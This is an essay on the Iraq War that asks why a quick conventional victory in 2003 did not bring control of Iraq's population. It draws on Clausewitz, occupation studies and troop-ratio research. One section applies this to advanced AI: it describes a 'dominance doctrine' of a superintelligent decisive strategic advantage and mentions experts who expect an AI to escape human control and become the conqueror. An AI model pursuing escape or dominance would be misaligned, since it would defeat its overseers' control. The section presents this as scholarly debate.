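# Defeating Armies and Controlling Populations: The Iraq War and the Limits of Superior Intelligence

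## What separates defeating an army from controlling a population?

In March 2003 a US-led coalition invaded Iraq and took the capital, Baghdad, in 21 days. By June 2004 insurgents had attacked coalition forces and Iraqi infrastructure more than 13,000 times, according to *Operation IRAQI FREEDOM* (Perry, Darilek et al., 2015), a history of the war written for the US Army.

That is roughly thirty attacks a day for more than a year, all of them after the Iraqi army had ceased to exist as a fighting force. Many strong states have destroyed an opposing army quickly and then failed to get the people of the country to obey them, and Iraq is a well-documented case. Occupying a country can take as many troops as defeating its army, because an occupier has to deal with everyone who lives there and not only with what is left of the enemy army. *Occupational Hazards* (Edelstein 2004), a study of 24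 military occupations since the Napoleonic Wars, opens with a dispute over this point. In February 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the chief of staff of the US Army, told the Senate that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand troops. Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, answered within two days that it was not logical to need as many forces after the war as to win it.

### The two tasks

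One side wins a decisive conventional victory when the enemy's organised armed forces are destroyed or collapse and can no longer contest its movements. It has durable control of a territory when it can keep making the people there obey its rules, directly or through a local government, without continual fighting.

Conventional victory means overcoming a limited number of people, most of them in uniform, along with their officers and equipment. The attacker does not need to change their minds, because it achieves its purpose whether they die, surrender or go home. Most Iraqi soldiers in 2003 chose not to fight. The defeat has to last only until the attacker has done what it came to do, and it is easy to confirm, because the attacker's columns can then move freely. The attacker fails if the opposing army is still fighting effectively when the attacker runs out of men, money or patience.

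Control depends on compliance, which means obeying a ruler's orders, whether from belief, interest, habit or fear. A shopkeeper who pays his taxes because he likes the new government complies, and so does his neighbour who pays because he is afraid of prison. A ruler also needs some people to do more than obey. Somebody has to run the waterworks, staff the courts and tell the police who planted the bomb. Collaboration here means help of this kind from local people, whether information, administration or armed service, and the term implies no moral judgment.

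When a policeman takes off his uniform and goes home, he makes it a little easier for an invader to defeat the army but much harder to control the population. Perry and colleagues describe this happening in Baghdad in April 2003, where the Iraqi police and army had deserted and looters wrecked much of the infrastructure that US forces had taken care not to bomb.

Patricia Sullivan, a political scientist, draws nearly the same line in her theory of why strong states lose small wars. She separates objectives that a state can reach by brute force alone from those that require the other side's compliance, according to *power play*, a University of Georgia article about her research. Driving Saddam Hussein's army out of Kuwait in 1991 and overthrowing his government in 2003 were brute-force objectives. Quelling sectarian violence afterwards and building support for a new government required compliance.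 Military interventions by major powers with brute-force objectives lasted 15 months on average and 75 per cent of them succeeded, according to *Patricia L. Sullivan*, a Scholars Strategy Network profile that summarises her papers. Interventions that depended on compliance lasted 36 months on average, and the intervening state eventually achieved its main political objective in fewer than half of them.

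These figures fit the Iraqi pattern but do not quite measure it, because Sullivan's definition of compliance includes a foreign government giving in to pressure, which is different from a population obeying a ruler. States also do not choose their objectives at random, so some of the gap may come from differences in the opponents and disputes that go with each type of objective.

### How to tell whether control has succeeded

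An occupation is a foreign army's rule over territory it does not claim as its own. Edelstein adds that the occupier must intend from the start to leave, though it need not set a date. That intention separates occupation from annexation, in which a state permanently absorbs territory into its homeland, and from colonialism, in which the ruler may promise eventual independence but is willing to stay indefinitely. Edelstein also excludes brief interventions such as the American ones in Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989, because the United States exerted little political control there.

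Success is harder to define for an occupation because it is meant to be temporary. An annexing power has lost if it stops ruling, but an occupier intends to stop, so it has to leave behind a local government that people obey and that does not turn on the former occupier. Edelstein judges occupations by the occupier's security. By this standard, the territory should not threaten the occupier or destabilize the surrounding region, and ideally the new state becomes friendly. Occupations that he calls comprehensive also try to build a particular political system and a working economy. The standard example is the American occupation of Japan after 1945, though he argues that even there the rebuilding served the security aim.

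Edelstein acknowledges that success is hard to judge, because most occupations achieve some of what the occupier wanted and miss the rest. Occupiers also tend to stay until they have enough stability to claim some success, so counting orderly departures would overstate how well they did. He therefore weighs what an occupier achieved against the lives lost and money spent. A long occupation isn't necessarily a success either. He counts the United States' early twentieth-century occupations of Haiti and the Dominican Republic as failures, although both lasted for years.

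Control can fail in several ways, and not all of them are visible at the time. An insurgency may develop, with fighters who live among civilians organising armed resistance to a government or occupier. Counterinsurgency, the military, police and political effort to defeat it, may succeed but require sacrifices that no one at home would have agreed to in advance. The occupier may leave early and have to come back. Or the country may be calm while the soldiers are there and fall apart when they go. Counts of attacks, like the one from June 2004, can reveal an insurgency but not whether calm will last after the soldiers leave. They can also mislead, since a district may be quiet because the insurgents already run it.

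Two more terms help explain why control is difficult. The identification problem is the difficulty of telling resisters from the civilians they live among. Tank crews face it much less often, because enemy tanks are usually easy to recognize. The force ratio is the number of soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants. It is a crude measure, but it shows what was wrong with Rumsfeld's comparison. A weak army takes fewer troops to defeat, but the number needed to police a country depends mainly on its population, which does not shrink when the army collapses.

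### Clausewitz's three objects

The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz drew a similar distinction in *On War*, which he left unfinished at his death in 1831. Early in the book, he asks what it would take to disarm an enemy state completely, and he distinguishes between its armed forces, its territory and its will.

Clausewitz argues that an attacker must destroy the enemy's armed forces, meaning reduce them to a state in which they can no longer carry on the fight, and then occupy the country so that it cannot raise a new army. Even after both are done, the war continues until the enemy's will is broken, which happens when the government and its allies sign a peace or when the people submit. Until then, fighting can break out again inside the occupied country, or allies can revive it from outside.

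The order matters because each step removes one means of resistance and leaves another. An army withers without a country to supply it, but people can still resist in other ways after their army is gone. In Iraq, the coalition fully achieved the first object but only nominally achieved the second. The third could then be achieved only by the slower route, the submission of the people, because there was soon no Iraqi government left to sign an agreement.

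Clausewitz remarks that even the outcome of a whole war is not always final, since the defeated state often regards it as a passing misfortune that later political circumstances may put right. This makes it hard to choose when to judge a conquest. A judgment on Iraq in May 2003 would have been very different from one in June 2004, and there is no obvious date for a final one. An army's defeat is clear within weeks, but it may take a generation to know whether a population has accepted a ruler.

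### Three political aims

States fight to get something from the other side, not for control itself, and what they want determines how much control they need. At least three aims need to be distinguished.

The most demanding form of control is governing a territory directly. The victor makes the rules, hires the officials, pays the police and takes the blame when the electricity fails. The coalition governed Iraq this way until the summer of 2004. Direct rule requires nearly everyone to comply and a great many people to collaborate for as long as it lasts.

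A victor can also rule through a local government. This takes fewer soldiers, since local officials speak the language and know whom to ask, but it works only if the population obeys the government and the government keeps doing roughly what the victor wants. These requirements can conflict. People are less likely to obey a government that looks like a puppet, but a truly independent one may refuse its patron. In 2004, Edelstein observed that Washington was having difficulty convincing many Iraqis that it meant to hand power to a government that would represent their interests rather than American ones.

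The remaining aim is to force a concession from outside, such as a border change, a payment, or the end of a weapons programme. The enemy's own government stays in place and keeps governing. Only a few leaders have to comply, and they need only prefer conceding to the alternative. Clausewitz saw that most wars end this way, with neither side disarmed, because one side comes to think that it is unlikely to win or that winning would require too great a sacrifice. Coercion requires a government strong enough to deliver what it promises, but it also leaves that government free to cheat. The United States and its partners spent the 1990s trying to contain Saddam Hussein with sanctions and inspections. Perry and colleagues rate the effort as largely successful, but frustration at his apparent ability to evade the sanctions and keep his grip on the country helped bring on the invasion.

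The aims can mix. After the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, German troops occupied six French departments until France had paid reparations, solely to secure that concession. Aims can also change during a war. The invasion of Iraq began with the aim of removing a regime, which force alone could achieve, but became direct rule when no replacement was ready.

### Why the distinction matters for AI

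The difference between conquest and control now also matters in arguments about advanced AI. Superintelligence means an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including strategy and persuasion. Some writers expect that whoever first builds one will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate all rivals combined. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025), a survey of expert opinion, calls this the dominance doctrine. On this view, AI takes over AI research, a small lead becomes a huge one, and the leader develops weapons that can cheaply disable every opponent's defences. The leader may then maintain a world order that nobody can challenge. Other experts in the survey expect the AI itself to escape human control, in which case the conqueror would be the AI rather than a state.

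Sceptics reply by pointing to Iraq. Weisiger (2025), a political scientist, argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that even a decisive conventional victory won with advanced AI would leave the political obstacles in place. The United States had enough military capacity in Iraq and Afghanistan but still failed to impose its preferred form of government. This is a good argument against the view that more firepower brings obedience, but it is weaker against the view that the occupiers lacked good judgment, which a superintelligence would supply.

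The two camps also consider different political aims. Weisiger's examples concern remaking a country's government. One use that Amadori and colleagues describe for a decisive strategic advantage is forcing rivals, by threat or attack, to shut down their AI programmes. That concession would be imposed from outside the country and would require far less of the population than a change of government.

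Soldiers use the word "intelligence" for what spies and sensors collect. It is clearer to call that information and keep "intelligence" for the ability to reason, plan and persuade. Clausewitz defined information in war as all the knowledge we have of the enemy and his country. He thought that much of it was contradictory, more of it was false, and most of it was doubtful. He describes an inexperienced officer who receives one report after another, each confirming the last, until he acts in haste and discovers that all of them were wrong. The officer lacks discrimination, a sense of what is probable that comes from good judgment and from knowing people and things.

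Good information and good reasoning don't always occur together. An army may have excellent sensors and draw foolish conclusions from their data. A brilliant planner may not know which of 400 houses in a town hides the bomb-maker, and can't deduce the address if nobody who knows it will talk. A clever planner can still get more out of poor information by asking better questions or noticing which informant lies. But even if the occupier learns the address, the arrest yields only one more prisoner, and the neighbours still have to decide whether to obey.

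## Why did Iraq's army collapse in three weeks in 2003?

On paper, Iraq had a large army, with more than 350,000 troops, over 2,200 tanks and 4,000 artillery pieces, according to Stephen Hosmer's RAND study, *Why the Iraqi Resistance to the Coalition Invasion Was So Weak* (2007). Seventeen divisions belonged to the regular army and six to the Republican Guard, which the coalition expected to fight hardest. The American ground force that went to Baghdad was mainly two divisions, while a British division fought in the south. Perry and colleagues write that Iraq's defeat surprised no one, but its speed did.

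### From Kuwait to Tikrit

American planners wanted a second force to attack from Turkey. On 1 March the Turkish parliament fell a few votes short of the majority needed to let it in, so the main attack had to come from Kuwait alone.

The war began on 19 March with an air strike meant to end it at once. President Bush approved the strike because the CIA believed that Saddam Hussein was at a farm called Dora. One of the agency's agents then reported that rescuers had dug Saddam out of the rubble and taken him away by ambulance, but Saddam was still giving orders to his army two weeks later.

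The ground forces crossed the border soon after the strike. The 3rd Infantry Division drove up the west bank of the Euphrates, the 1st Marine Division advanced on a parallel route to the east, and the British turned towards Basra, Iraq's second-largest city. The Americans bypassed towns where they could, because their planners knew that occupying cities could take more troops than they had. In six days the leading units reached Najaf, about 160 kilometres south of Baghdad.

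This left their long supply roads lightly guarded. On 23 March part of an army maintenance company, 33 soldiers in 18 vehicles, missed a turn and drove into the city of Nasiriyah, where Iraqis fired on it from both sides of the road. Marines fought for the city's bridges the same day, and one company lost 18 dead and 36 wounded. That night a regiment of Apache helicopters attacked the Republican Guard's Medina Division near Karbala. The Iraqis shot down one helicopter and damaged all the others.

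Then a sandstorm grounded most helicopters, and Lieutenant General William Wallace, who commanded the army units, halted to build up supplies. He also needed to know how much of the Medina Division was left, but reports of bomb damage were arriving 48 hours late.

The advance resumed on 30 March. On 2 April a brigade of the 3rd Infantry Division reached a bridge over the Euphrates south of Baghdad. RealClearHistory's *How We Took Saddam and His Airport by Surprise* (2025), a participant's account, describes engineers removing the demolition charges by boat under cover of smoke, and the brigade then holding off a counterattack overnight. The division then took Baghdad's airport. On 5 April one of its tank battalions drove into Baghdad, a raid the soldiers called a "Thunder Run", and its brigade soon made a second. By American estimates the two raids killed between 1,000 and 2,000 militiamen.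 Saddam's statue came down on 9 April, and he left the city the next day. On 14 April American troops secured his home town, Tikrit, against less opposition than they expected.

By the end of April the United States had lost 109 people killed in action and 542 wounded. The capture of Basra cost three British lives. The number of Iraqi deaths is much less certain. The coalition captured about 7,000 Iraqis, or 2 per cent of the force, compared with more than 85,000 in the Gulf War of 1991. Most of the others took off their uniforms and went home, and when the main fighting ended no organised Iraqi unit was intact.

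### Speed, precision and information

General Richard Myers, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the campaign "a new American way of war". On this view, American columns moved faster than Iraqi commanders could react, precision weapons destroyed important targets without wrecking the country, and sensors showed American commanders where the enemy was. These advantages reinforced each other, since a bomb that can hit a single tank is useful only if its user knows where the tank is.

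The best evidence for this view comes from the air war. Ferris (2003) reports in *A New American Way of War?* that American forces could bomb a target three metres square within 20 minutes of detecting it. Aircraft flying to Baghdad received their targets as they reached the edge of the city. When Republican Guard divisions moved south to defend the capital, sensors tracked them and aircraft destroyed much of their equipment on the way.

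The argument also had consequences for budgets. If speed and information had won the war, the United States could plan to fight future wars with smaller armies and more electronics. Duncan Hunter, who chaired a House Armed Services Committee hearing on the war in October 2003, was doubtful. He pointed out that chess players know where every piece is and can move with perfect precision, and still lose.

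### The case for Iraqi weakness

Stephen Biddle, then at the US Army War College, led a team that conducted 176 interviews with American, British and Iraqi participants and inspected some of the battlefields. He wanted to explain why so few coalition soldiers died and so little of Iraq's infrastructure was destroyed. He concluded that American strengths alone could not explain these outcomes, and that Iraqi weakness may have been a necessary condition for them. He did not argue that a better Iraqi army would have won.

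Many Iraqi soldiers deserted before the invading columns came near, so the speed of the advance doesn't explain why they left. In one battalion of 520 men, 90 deserted before the bombing started, and the commander had already shown his officers a plan for surrender. Only 150 men were left when he surrendered. Speed may even have increased resistance in Nasiriyah. The maintenance company ambushed there got lost partly because it was struggling to keep up, and some marine officers came to believe that the ambush persuaded Iraqi soldiers to fight when they had been about to go home.

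The bridges and oil wells also survived because the Iraqis mostly did not try to destroy them, not because the invasion was fast. An engineer can blow up a properly wired bridge in seconds, faster than any tank can reach it. In 1991 Iraqi engineers had needed only about a month to prepare Kuwait's oil fields for destruction, so they had both the time and the knowledge to destroy much more than they did in 2003. Officers at one port told Biddle's team that they would have disobeyed an order to wreck it, because it belonged to the Iraqi people.

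The Iraqis who did fight were brave but fought very badly. Militiamen charged tanks in the open. Baghdad had few prepared positions, and many of those were outdoors, behind a single layer of sandbags. American armour could survive such attacks. Ferris quotes a marine colonel who said that some of his tanks had taken seven rocket-propelled grenades. Skilled defenders inside buildings are harder to defeat. In one series of American exercises, marines suffered about 100 simulated casualties while defeating 160 defenders in a mock city.

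Biddle's argument depends on how a more skilled Iraqi army would have fared, which can't be tested directly. But his evidence includes a comparison with al-Qaeda's fighters in Afghanistan in 2001–02, who faced similar American technology. They used cover far better than the Iraqis did and were much harder to kill from the air.

### What was wrong with the Iraqi army

Hosmer attributes much of the Iraqi army's poor performance to Saddam himself, drawing on interviews with Iraqi officers and published results of the interrogations of Saddam's senior officials. Saddam thought that he could avoid a war, that any American attack would be limited to bombing, and that if the Americans did invade, his army would hold out long enough to force a settlement. He worried more about Iran. Much of the regular army therefore stayed near the Iranian border or faced the Kurds in the north, leaving few regular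 troops to block an advance west of the Euphrates.

Saddam also worried about his own generals, so he thoroughly coup-proofed the army, meaning he organised it so that it could not overthrow him. He gave important commands to relatives and clansmen, divided his forces among separate chains of command, and barred commanders from consulting those in other chains, even the leaders of neighbouring units. He kept the regular army and the Republican Guard out of Baghdad. As a result, his heavy divisions waited outside the capital, where aircraft could destroy them, while lightly armed militias defended the streets.

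Few people dared to tell him any of this. In December 2002 Republican Guard commanders heard a plan to defend Baghdad in four concentric rings, with troops falling back from one to the next. Some doubted that troops could do this under American air attack. Their superiors replied that Saddam had already signed the plan, so nobody could change it. On 2 April, with American troops approaching from the south, Saddam decided that their advance was a deception and sent divisions to the north of the city to meet what he believed was the real attack, from Jordan.

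Even so, Hosmer considers poor morale the central reason for the collapse. Service conditions were miserable, soldiers saw little reason to die for Saddam, and most expected to lose. Fear of punishment had kept them in the ranks, but once the regime seemed likely to fall, that fear disappeared and officers began helping their men to leave. The militias and foreign volunteers fought longer because the militiamen would lose their position if the regime fell and the foreigners had come to fight the invaders.

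Hosmer finds the prisoners' accounts credible because officers who were never detained told journalists much the same thing, ordinary soldiers confirmed it, and it matches what the army did. He acknowledges that defeated officers have an interest in blaming their dictator and that some of the prisoners had been able to compare their answers.

Low Iraqi morale was partly a result of American strength, though. Many Iraqis deserted because they thought it was hopeless to fight an enemy with such superior weapons, and the bombing convinced others to desert. The Iraqi army was also weaker in 2003 because of its defeat in 1991 and the sanctions that followed, which prevented it from replacing lost equipment. Some of the weakness that Biddle and Hosmer describe therefore resulted from earlier American power.

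### Two views of the same battlefield

American officers disagreed about how well they could see the enemy. General John Abizaid, the campaign's deputy commander, said that no force had ever had such a complete picture of an enemy's positions. Officers of the 1st Marine Division wrote in their review that they "found the enemy by running into them".

Perry and colleagues conclude that both were right. Sensor coverage of Iraq was unprecedented, but the information went first to large headquarters at fixed sites, which had the staff and communications to use it. Brigades and smaller units on the move often lacked the high-capacity links needed to receive it once they had crossed the border. When they stopped, they could download what they had missed if they had a good enough connection, but they often didn't have time to download it all. Their analysts typically had only a few hours to work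 through the backlog.

Generals and front-line commanders also needed different information. A general deciding where to send aircraft can make good use of an enemy division's location, but a captain needs to know whether anyone is in the trench in front of him at that moment. Front-line commanders received reports of hundreds of prepared Iraqi positions on the roads to Baghdad, but little about how strongly the Iraqis held them. They had much better information about their own forces. Blue Force Tracker, a satellite-linked system, showed friendly vehicles on a digital map and worked well enough to guide units through towns at night.

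Even accurate information could be about the wrong enemy. Robert Scales, a retired general, told the House committee about a commander who crossed the border knowing the position of almost every tank in one Iraqi division. His attackers came in pickup trucks and sport utility vehicles, and by the time he reached Baghdad he had plenty of anti-tank rounds left but was desperately short of machine-gun ammunition. Satellite images can show how many tanks there are, but not whether the crews intend to fight. In some towns, special forces soldiers already inside warned the approaching cavalry that the tanks were empty and the militia was waiting.

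### How much was better thinking?

American commanders made some very good decisions. They made Baghdad their main objective, accepted the risk to their supply lines, and invaded without the long bombing campaign that Saddam seems to have expected after 1991. They also tried to deceive him. The ships carrying the division that Turkey had turned away stayed in the eastern Mediterranean, partly to keep Iraqi troops in the north. Ferris doubts that this made much difference, since Saddam needed no encouragement to leave most of those troops there.

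The coalition also made large mistakes. It planned for a war of 125 days and feared chemical weapons that Iraq did not have, so its troops fought in protective suits. It hoped to bring down the regime by subversion but could not. Wallace remarked that the Iraqis were not the enemy his staff had war-gamed. None of these errors brought the coalition close to losing the campaign, which suggests that its advantage came mostly from control of the air, armour that Iraqi weapons could rarely penetrate, and well-trained crews. Ferris notes that the division and regimental commanders who decided on the armoured raids that finished the war did not have access to the information that headquarters had. They relied on their own judgment and on tanks that could survive if that judgment was wrong.

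The coalition's thinking was still much better than Iraq's, mainly because Iraq's was so poor. Hosmer finds it hard to imagine what Saddam could have done, short of surrendering unconditionally, that would have helped the coalition more. A cleverer Iraqi leader could have mined the roads, blown up the bridges and put his best troops in the cities. That would probably have made the war longer and bloodier without changing who won, because a better plan could not have given Iraq an air force or made its soldiers willing to die for the regime. Such a plan might also have required Saddam to trust his generals with troops in Baghdad, which he had good reason not to do.

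Better American thinking therefore deserves some credit for the speed and low losses of the coalition's victory, but much less for the victory itself. Because the opponent was so weak, the campaign can't show how much a cleverer attacker, human or machine, would gain against a competent army. It does suggest that Saddam's most damaging mistakes came before the fighting started. Hosmer thinks Saddam might have helped to prevent the invasion if he had recognised the danger after September 2001 and given weapons inspectors immediate and full cooperation.

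## Why did the coalition lose control of Iraq after it had won?

American leaders expected to take over a working government. *The U.S. Army and the Battle for Baghdad* (Johnson, Schaefer et al., 2019) explains that the prewar plans rested on the assumption that, after the army's defeat and Saddam Hussein's fall, Iraq's ministries, provinces and towns would carry on under new leaders backed by the United States.

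After Baghdad fell, almost everyone who had worked for the state went home. Outside the Kurdish north, which had governed itself since the early 1990s, there was no Iraqi government left to give orders to, so the coalition unexpectedly had to run the country itself. Johnson and colleagues think that for a short time afterward, Iraq could still have become either a defeated but orderly state or a chaotic one.

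### Looting and the missing police

Looting began on a small scale in April 2003 and spread quickly because nobody stopped it. Soldiers of the 3rd Infantry Division told the journalist Thomas Ricks that they had mostly stayed in their fighting positions because they had no orders to do anything else. They were also tired, and there weren't many of them. Ricks estimated that just establishing a presence in a city of five million would take 20,000 soldiers. Military police would have been the natural choice to stop the looting, but Perry and colleagues report that planners had assigned them to guard prisoners, important sites and supply roads, and then sent fewer than planned.

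Walter Slocombe, an official in the occupation government, described army bases where looters had torn the pipes out of the walls and the tiles off the kitchen floors. Repairing such bases took months and cost millions of dollars. Living conditions got much worse, and many Iraqis lost confidence in the Americans.

The looting also damaged the occupiers' authority. James Quinlivan, a RAND analyst, had argued in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995) that an intervention loses credibility and legitimacy unless it quickly establishes visible order in the capital. Many Iraqis had obeyed Saddam out of fear. They now watched thieves empty the ministries within sight of American soldiers, and had little reason to think the new rulers would enforce any rules.

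### How the invasion prepared the insurgency

Saddam did not plan a guerrilla war. Investigators looked for such a plan in captured documents and interrogations of his officials, and found none. But several steps he took to survive an American attack later helped the insurgents.

From August 2002 the Iraqi army hid equipment on farms and in private houses and scattered its ammunition around the country, so that bombing could not destroy it all at once. Anyone who wanted explosives after the war could easily find them. Saddam also gave weapons to Ba'ath Party members and loyal tribesmen so that they could harass an invader in the towns. Shortly before the war he released large numbers of criminals from prison. Thousands of foreign volunteers came to fight the invasion, and some of the survivors could not go home because they had no money or because their passports had been taken when they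 arrived. Iraqis carried out their first suicide car bombings against American troops during the invasion.

The way the coalition won also contributed to its loss of control. Its columns had bypassed many towns to reach Baghdad quickly, and there had been hardly any fighting in some of them. When American paratroopers drove into Fallujah, west of the capital, in late April, nobody cheered. The windows of the local party headquarters were intact, and the estates of prominent Ba'athists stood empty but undamaged, protected only by the party symbol on their gates.

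Perry and colleagues attribute the loss of control mainly to the disappearance of the Iraqi state. The mass desertion that made the invasion so easy left hundreds of thousands of soldiers, policemen and officials at large, and the coalition identified and detained only a small fraction of those who might fight it. The missing included members of a secret-service section that had made bombs for assassinations. Because the Iraqi army had mostly deserted instead of surrendering in formation, the coalition mostly did not get its weapons or a list of its soldiers' names.

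### Orders 1 and 2

On 12 May 2003 Paul Bremer arrived in Baghdad to head the Coalition Provisional Authority, the occupation government that replaced a smaller office under Jay Garner, a retired general. Within two weeks Bremer had issued the occupation's two most disputed orders.

Order 1, of 16 May, barred senior Ba'ath Party members, from the national command down to the rank of "group member", from public employment. Garner objected that this would drive between 30,000 and 50,000 people underground. Dov Zakheim, then the Pentagon's chief financial officer, writes in *From Victory to Failure* (2019) that virtually all bureaucrats had needed party membership to keep their jobs, so the purge broke the administration. The coalition needed these people's collaboration to govern. Perry and colleagues agree that the order probably went too far, but they suspect that it created fewer insurgents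 than Garner feared.

Order 2, of 23 May, dissolved the armed forces. Garner had planned to call soldiers back and put them to work on reconstruction. He thought the order put hundreds of thousands of breadwinners out of work and gave the insurgents potential recruits.

Slocombe defended Order 2, which abolished the army. He argued that the army had already dissolved itself and looters had wrecked its barracks, so a recall would have produced half a million men in need of food and shelter rather than a disciplined force that could keep order. He was probably right about what a recall would have produced in May 2003. But the coalition could pay soldiers without barracks, and it began paying stipends to most of them that summer. Even though the army existed mainly on paper, abolishing it meant that unemployed officers could no longer expect a recall, and so lost a reason to wait and see.

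### From insurgency to civil war

The US Army commissioned its own history of the war in 2013 and published it in January 2019. *The U.S. Army in the Iraq War*, by Joel Rayburn, Frank Sobchak and colleagues, describes a vacuum in the summer of 2003 that several groups rushed to fill. Arab Sunnis, a minority that had dominated Iraq under Saddam, formed resistance organisations, as did militants from the Shia majority. Islamist terrorists, Kurdish factions and the Iranian government pursued separate aims.

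American leaders responded by reducing their forces further and trying to hand civil authority to the United Nations or NATO. A series of terrorist attacks made both plans impossible. In April 2004 uprisings broke out across the country, and by then, Zakheim writes, the coalition was fighting two insurgencies at once. The Sunni insurgency drew support from resentment of what Sunnis saw as American favouritism towards the Shia. The Shia one centred on the Jaysh al-Mahdi, a militia led by the cleric Muqtada al-Sadr, who wanted the Americans out and hoped to dominate Shia politics. Photographs of American guards abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib became public that spring.

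New commanders arrived in mid-2004 with a clearer plan to retake the towns that insurgents controlled, hold elections, and gradually transfer the fighting to Iraqi forces. The insurgents lost Fallujah and other strongholds, but all of their groups could still rebuild, and the Americans rarely had enough troops to stay in the towns they had cleared.

The elections made matters worse. Most Sunnis boycotted the vote of January 2005, partly out of fear and partly because the offensives had mainly hit Sunni areas. Sobchak told Tufts Now, a university news site, that they won 3 or 4 per cent of the vote, about a fifth of their share of the population. Very few Sunnis therefore helped write the constitution. In October they turned out in large numbers and about 95 per cent voted against it, but it passed anyway. American officials welcomed the high turnout, but many Sunnis concluded that voting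 was useless and, according to Sobchak, took up arms again.

Meanwhile al-Qaeda in Iraq, under Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, was bombing Shia civilians to start a sectarian war. Shia parties, which now controlled the government, retaliated against Sunni civilians. The Badr Corps, an Iranian-backed Shia militia, ran death squads, while Iran's allies established themselves in the Interior Ministry, which controlled the police. Sunnis and Shia each relied on their own militias for protection, and those militias killed civilians from the other community.

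Coalition commanders still thought that most of the violence was resistance to foreign troops, so they closed bases, reduced patrols and gave more responsibility to Iraqi units. Rayburn and colleagues argue that this brought the civil war on faster, because most Sunnis regarded those units as their enemies. In February 2006 bombers destroyed much of the al-Askari mosque in Samarra, a major Shia shrine. Many accounts date the civil war from that attack, but Rayburn and colleagues think that it had been going on for some time and that the commanders only recognised it then. The commanders kept to their plan even after recognising it.

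By autumn 2006 the Pentagon was reporting about 960 attacks a week, or more than 130 a day, up from roughly thirty a day in the first year. Iraq Body Count, a project that tallies civilian deaths from press and official records, lists about 12,000 deaths for 2003, many of them during the invasion, a similar number for 2004, more than 16,000 for 2005 and more than 29,000 for 2006. These are minimum figures, since many deaths went unrecorded. American military deaths reached 3,000 at the end of 2006.

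Iraqis had turned against the occupation well before then. In a May 2004 poll commissioned by the Coalition Provisional Authority, 92 per cent of respondents in six cities described coalition troops as occupiers and 2 per cent as liberators. But "occupiers" was legally accurate, and people can obey an occupier they dislike, so a later question about support for attacks was more revealing. In September 2006 the University of Maryland's Program on International Policy Attitudes found that 61 per cent of Iraqis approved of attacks on US-led forces, up from 47 per cent in January. Most of the increase came from the Shia, who had gained more power from the invasion than any other group.

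### Twenty per thousand

Robert Gates, who succeeded Donald Rumsfeld as Secretary of Defense, told the Senate in 2006 that there had been "clearly insufficient troops" to establish control after the invasion, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Quinlivan produced the best-known estimate of how many would have been enough.

In his 1995 article he calculated the force ratio for several past operations. He left out the number of guerrillas, which he thought had little to do with how many troops were needed. The table compares some of his cases with Iraq.

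| Operation | Soldiers and police | Population | Per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punjab, India, early 1990s | 115,000 | 20.2 million | 5.7 |
| Iraq, 2003 (coalition troops only) | about 150,000 | about 25 million | 6 |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 (US troops only) | 24,000 | 3.6 million | 6.7 |
| Malaya, 1952 | 111,000 | 5.5 million | 20 |
| Northern Ireland, from about 1970 | 32,000 | 1.6 million | 20 |

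The 1995 article sets no standard, and Quinlivan warns in it that the cases are "suggestive rather than definitive". In a 2003 essay, quoted at length in OxBlog's *Three Not So Easy Pieces* (2003), he applied a ratio of 20 troops per thousand people to Iraq. At that ratio, the country's 25 million people would have required 500,000 troops. The coalition had about 150,000, less than a third of that. Baghdad alone, with five million people, would have required 100,000.

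Keeping half a million soldiers in Iraq would have required a total force of 2.5 million if each one served six months and then spent two years at home resting and retraining. Quinlivan called this clearly not feasible and concluded that Iraq needed its own security forces quickly. James Dobbins, an American diplomat who had studied earlier occupations, suggested a compromise of 250,000 to 350,000 soldiers in an interview for *Occupation*, an article on an anti-war website. That would have been 10 to 14 per thousand inhabitants.

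The calculation is also weak because the Iraqi figure counts only foreign troops, whereas about 71,000 of the 111,000 in Malaya, where Britain fought a communist insurgency, were police and special constables. Iraq's own army had more than 350,000 soldiers before the war. Adding them to the 150,000 coalition troops would have brought the total to Quinlivan's half million. That total greatly overstates what the Iraqi army could have contributed, since soldiers aren't policemen and many of these had no wish to serve. But the coalition needed Iraqis more because it sent so few foreign troops, so the shortage of troops and the dissolution of the army are hard to treat as separate mistakes.

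The benchmark is also a doubtful predictor of success. Northern Ireland had 20 security personnel per thousand residents for more than 25 years. In Punjab, India put down a Sikh revolt with fewer than six per thousand, though critics accused its forces of hundreds of disappearances and summary executions. After October 1945, the US Army policed its zone of Germany with about two per thousand, where the population hardly resisted.

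Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist, tested such thresholds systematically in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011), using data on 171 campaigns since the First World War. He found that governments with more troops per inhabitant succeeded more often, but the relationship was modest. Neither 20 per thousand nor any other threshold reliably separated success from failure. Woodford (2016), in an article also called *Manpower and Counterinsurgency*, found that several recent analyses generally agree on a positive relationship.

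Studies of troop ratios reach different results partly because researchers measure different things. Some divide the number of troops by the population of the whole country, others by the population of the area where the fighting takes place. In Iraq, leaving out the Kurds, about a fifth of the population, raises the ratio from 6 to 7.5 troops per 1,000 people. Some researchers count a campaign as successful if the government's army avoids defeat, while others also require a lasting political result. Governments also tend to send more troops where the insurgency is worse, which makes troops look less useful than they are.

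The calculation shows that the coalition was trying to control a hostile and disorganised country with a force that had few successful precedents, all in smaller emergencies or much harsher campaigns. It can't show that 500,000 soldiers would have held Iraq, or that 150,000 were bound to fail. The American Interest's *The Numbers Racket* (2006) gives another reason to be wary of the debate over troop numbers. Before the war, opponents had raised the issue partly to draw attention to the war's costs, and critics later treated General Shinseki's rough estimate of several hundred thousand as the number that should have gone.

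### What would more troops have changed?

More soldiers would have helped most in the first weeks. Perry and colleagues conclude that a substantially larger force could have limited the looting and guarded arms dumps and borders, and that this would probably have kept the insurgency from gaining so strong a foothold. But the troops also needed orders to stop looters. Without them, a second division in Baghdad might have stayed in its fighting positions, as the first did.

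Brookings' *Operation Iraqi Freedom and the Future of the U.S. Military* blames poor planning at the Pentagon and at Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war, more than any lack of capacity among the troops. The record partly supports this. A 2002 directive made the army responsible for providing forces to occupy foreign territory and set up a temporary military government, yet nobody told it to plan for the collapse of the Iraqi state. Even so, Johnson and colleagues judge that the military lacked the capacity to secure the whole country. With better orders, troops could have protected the ministries in Baghdad, but there still would not have been enough of them to garrison Fallujah and the other towns.

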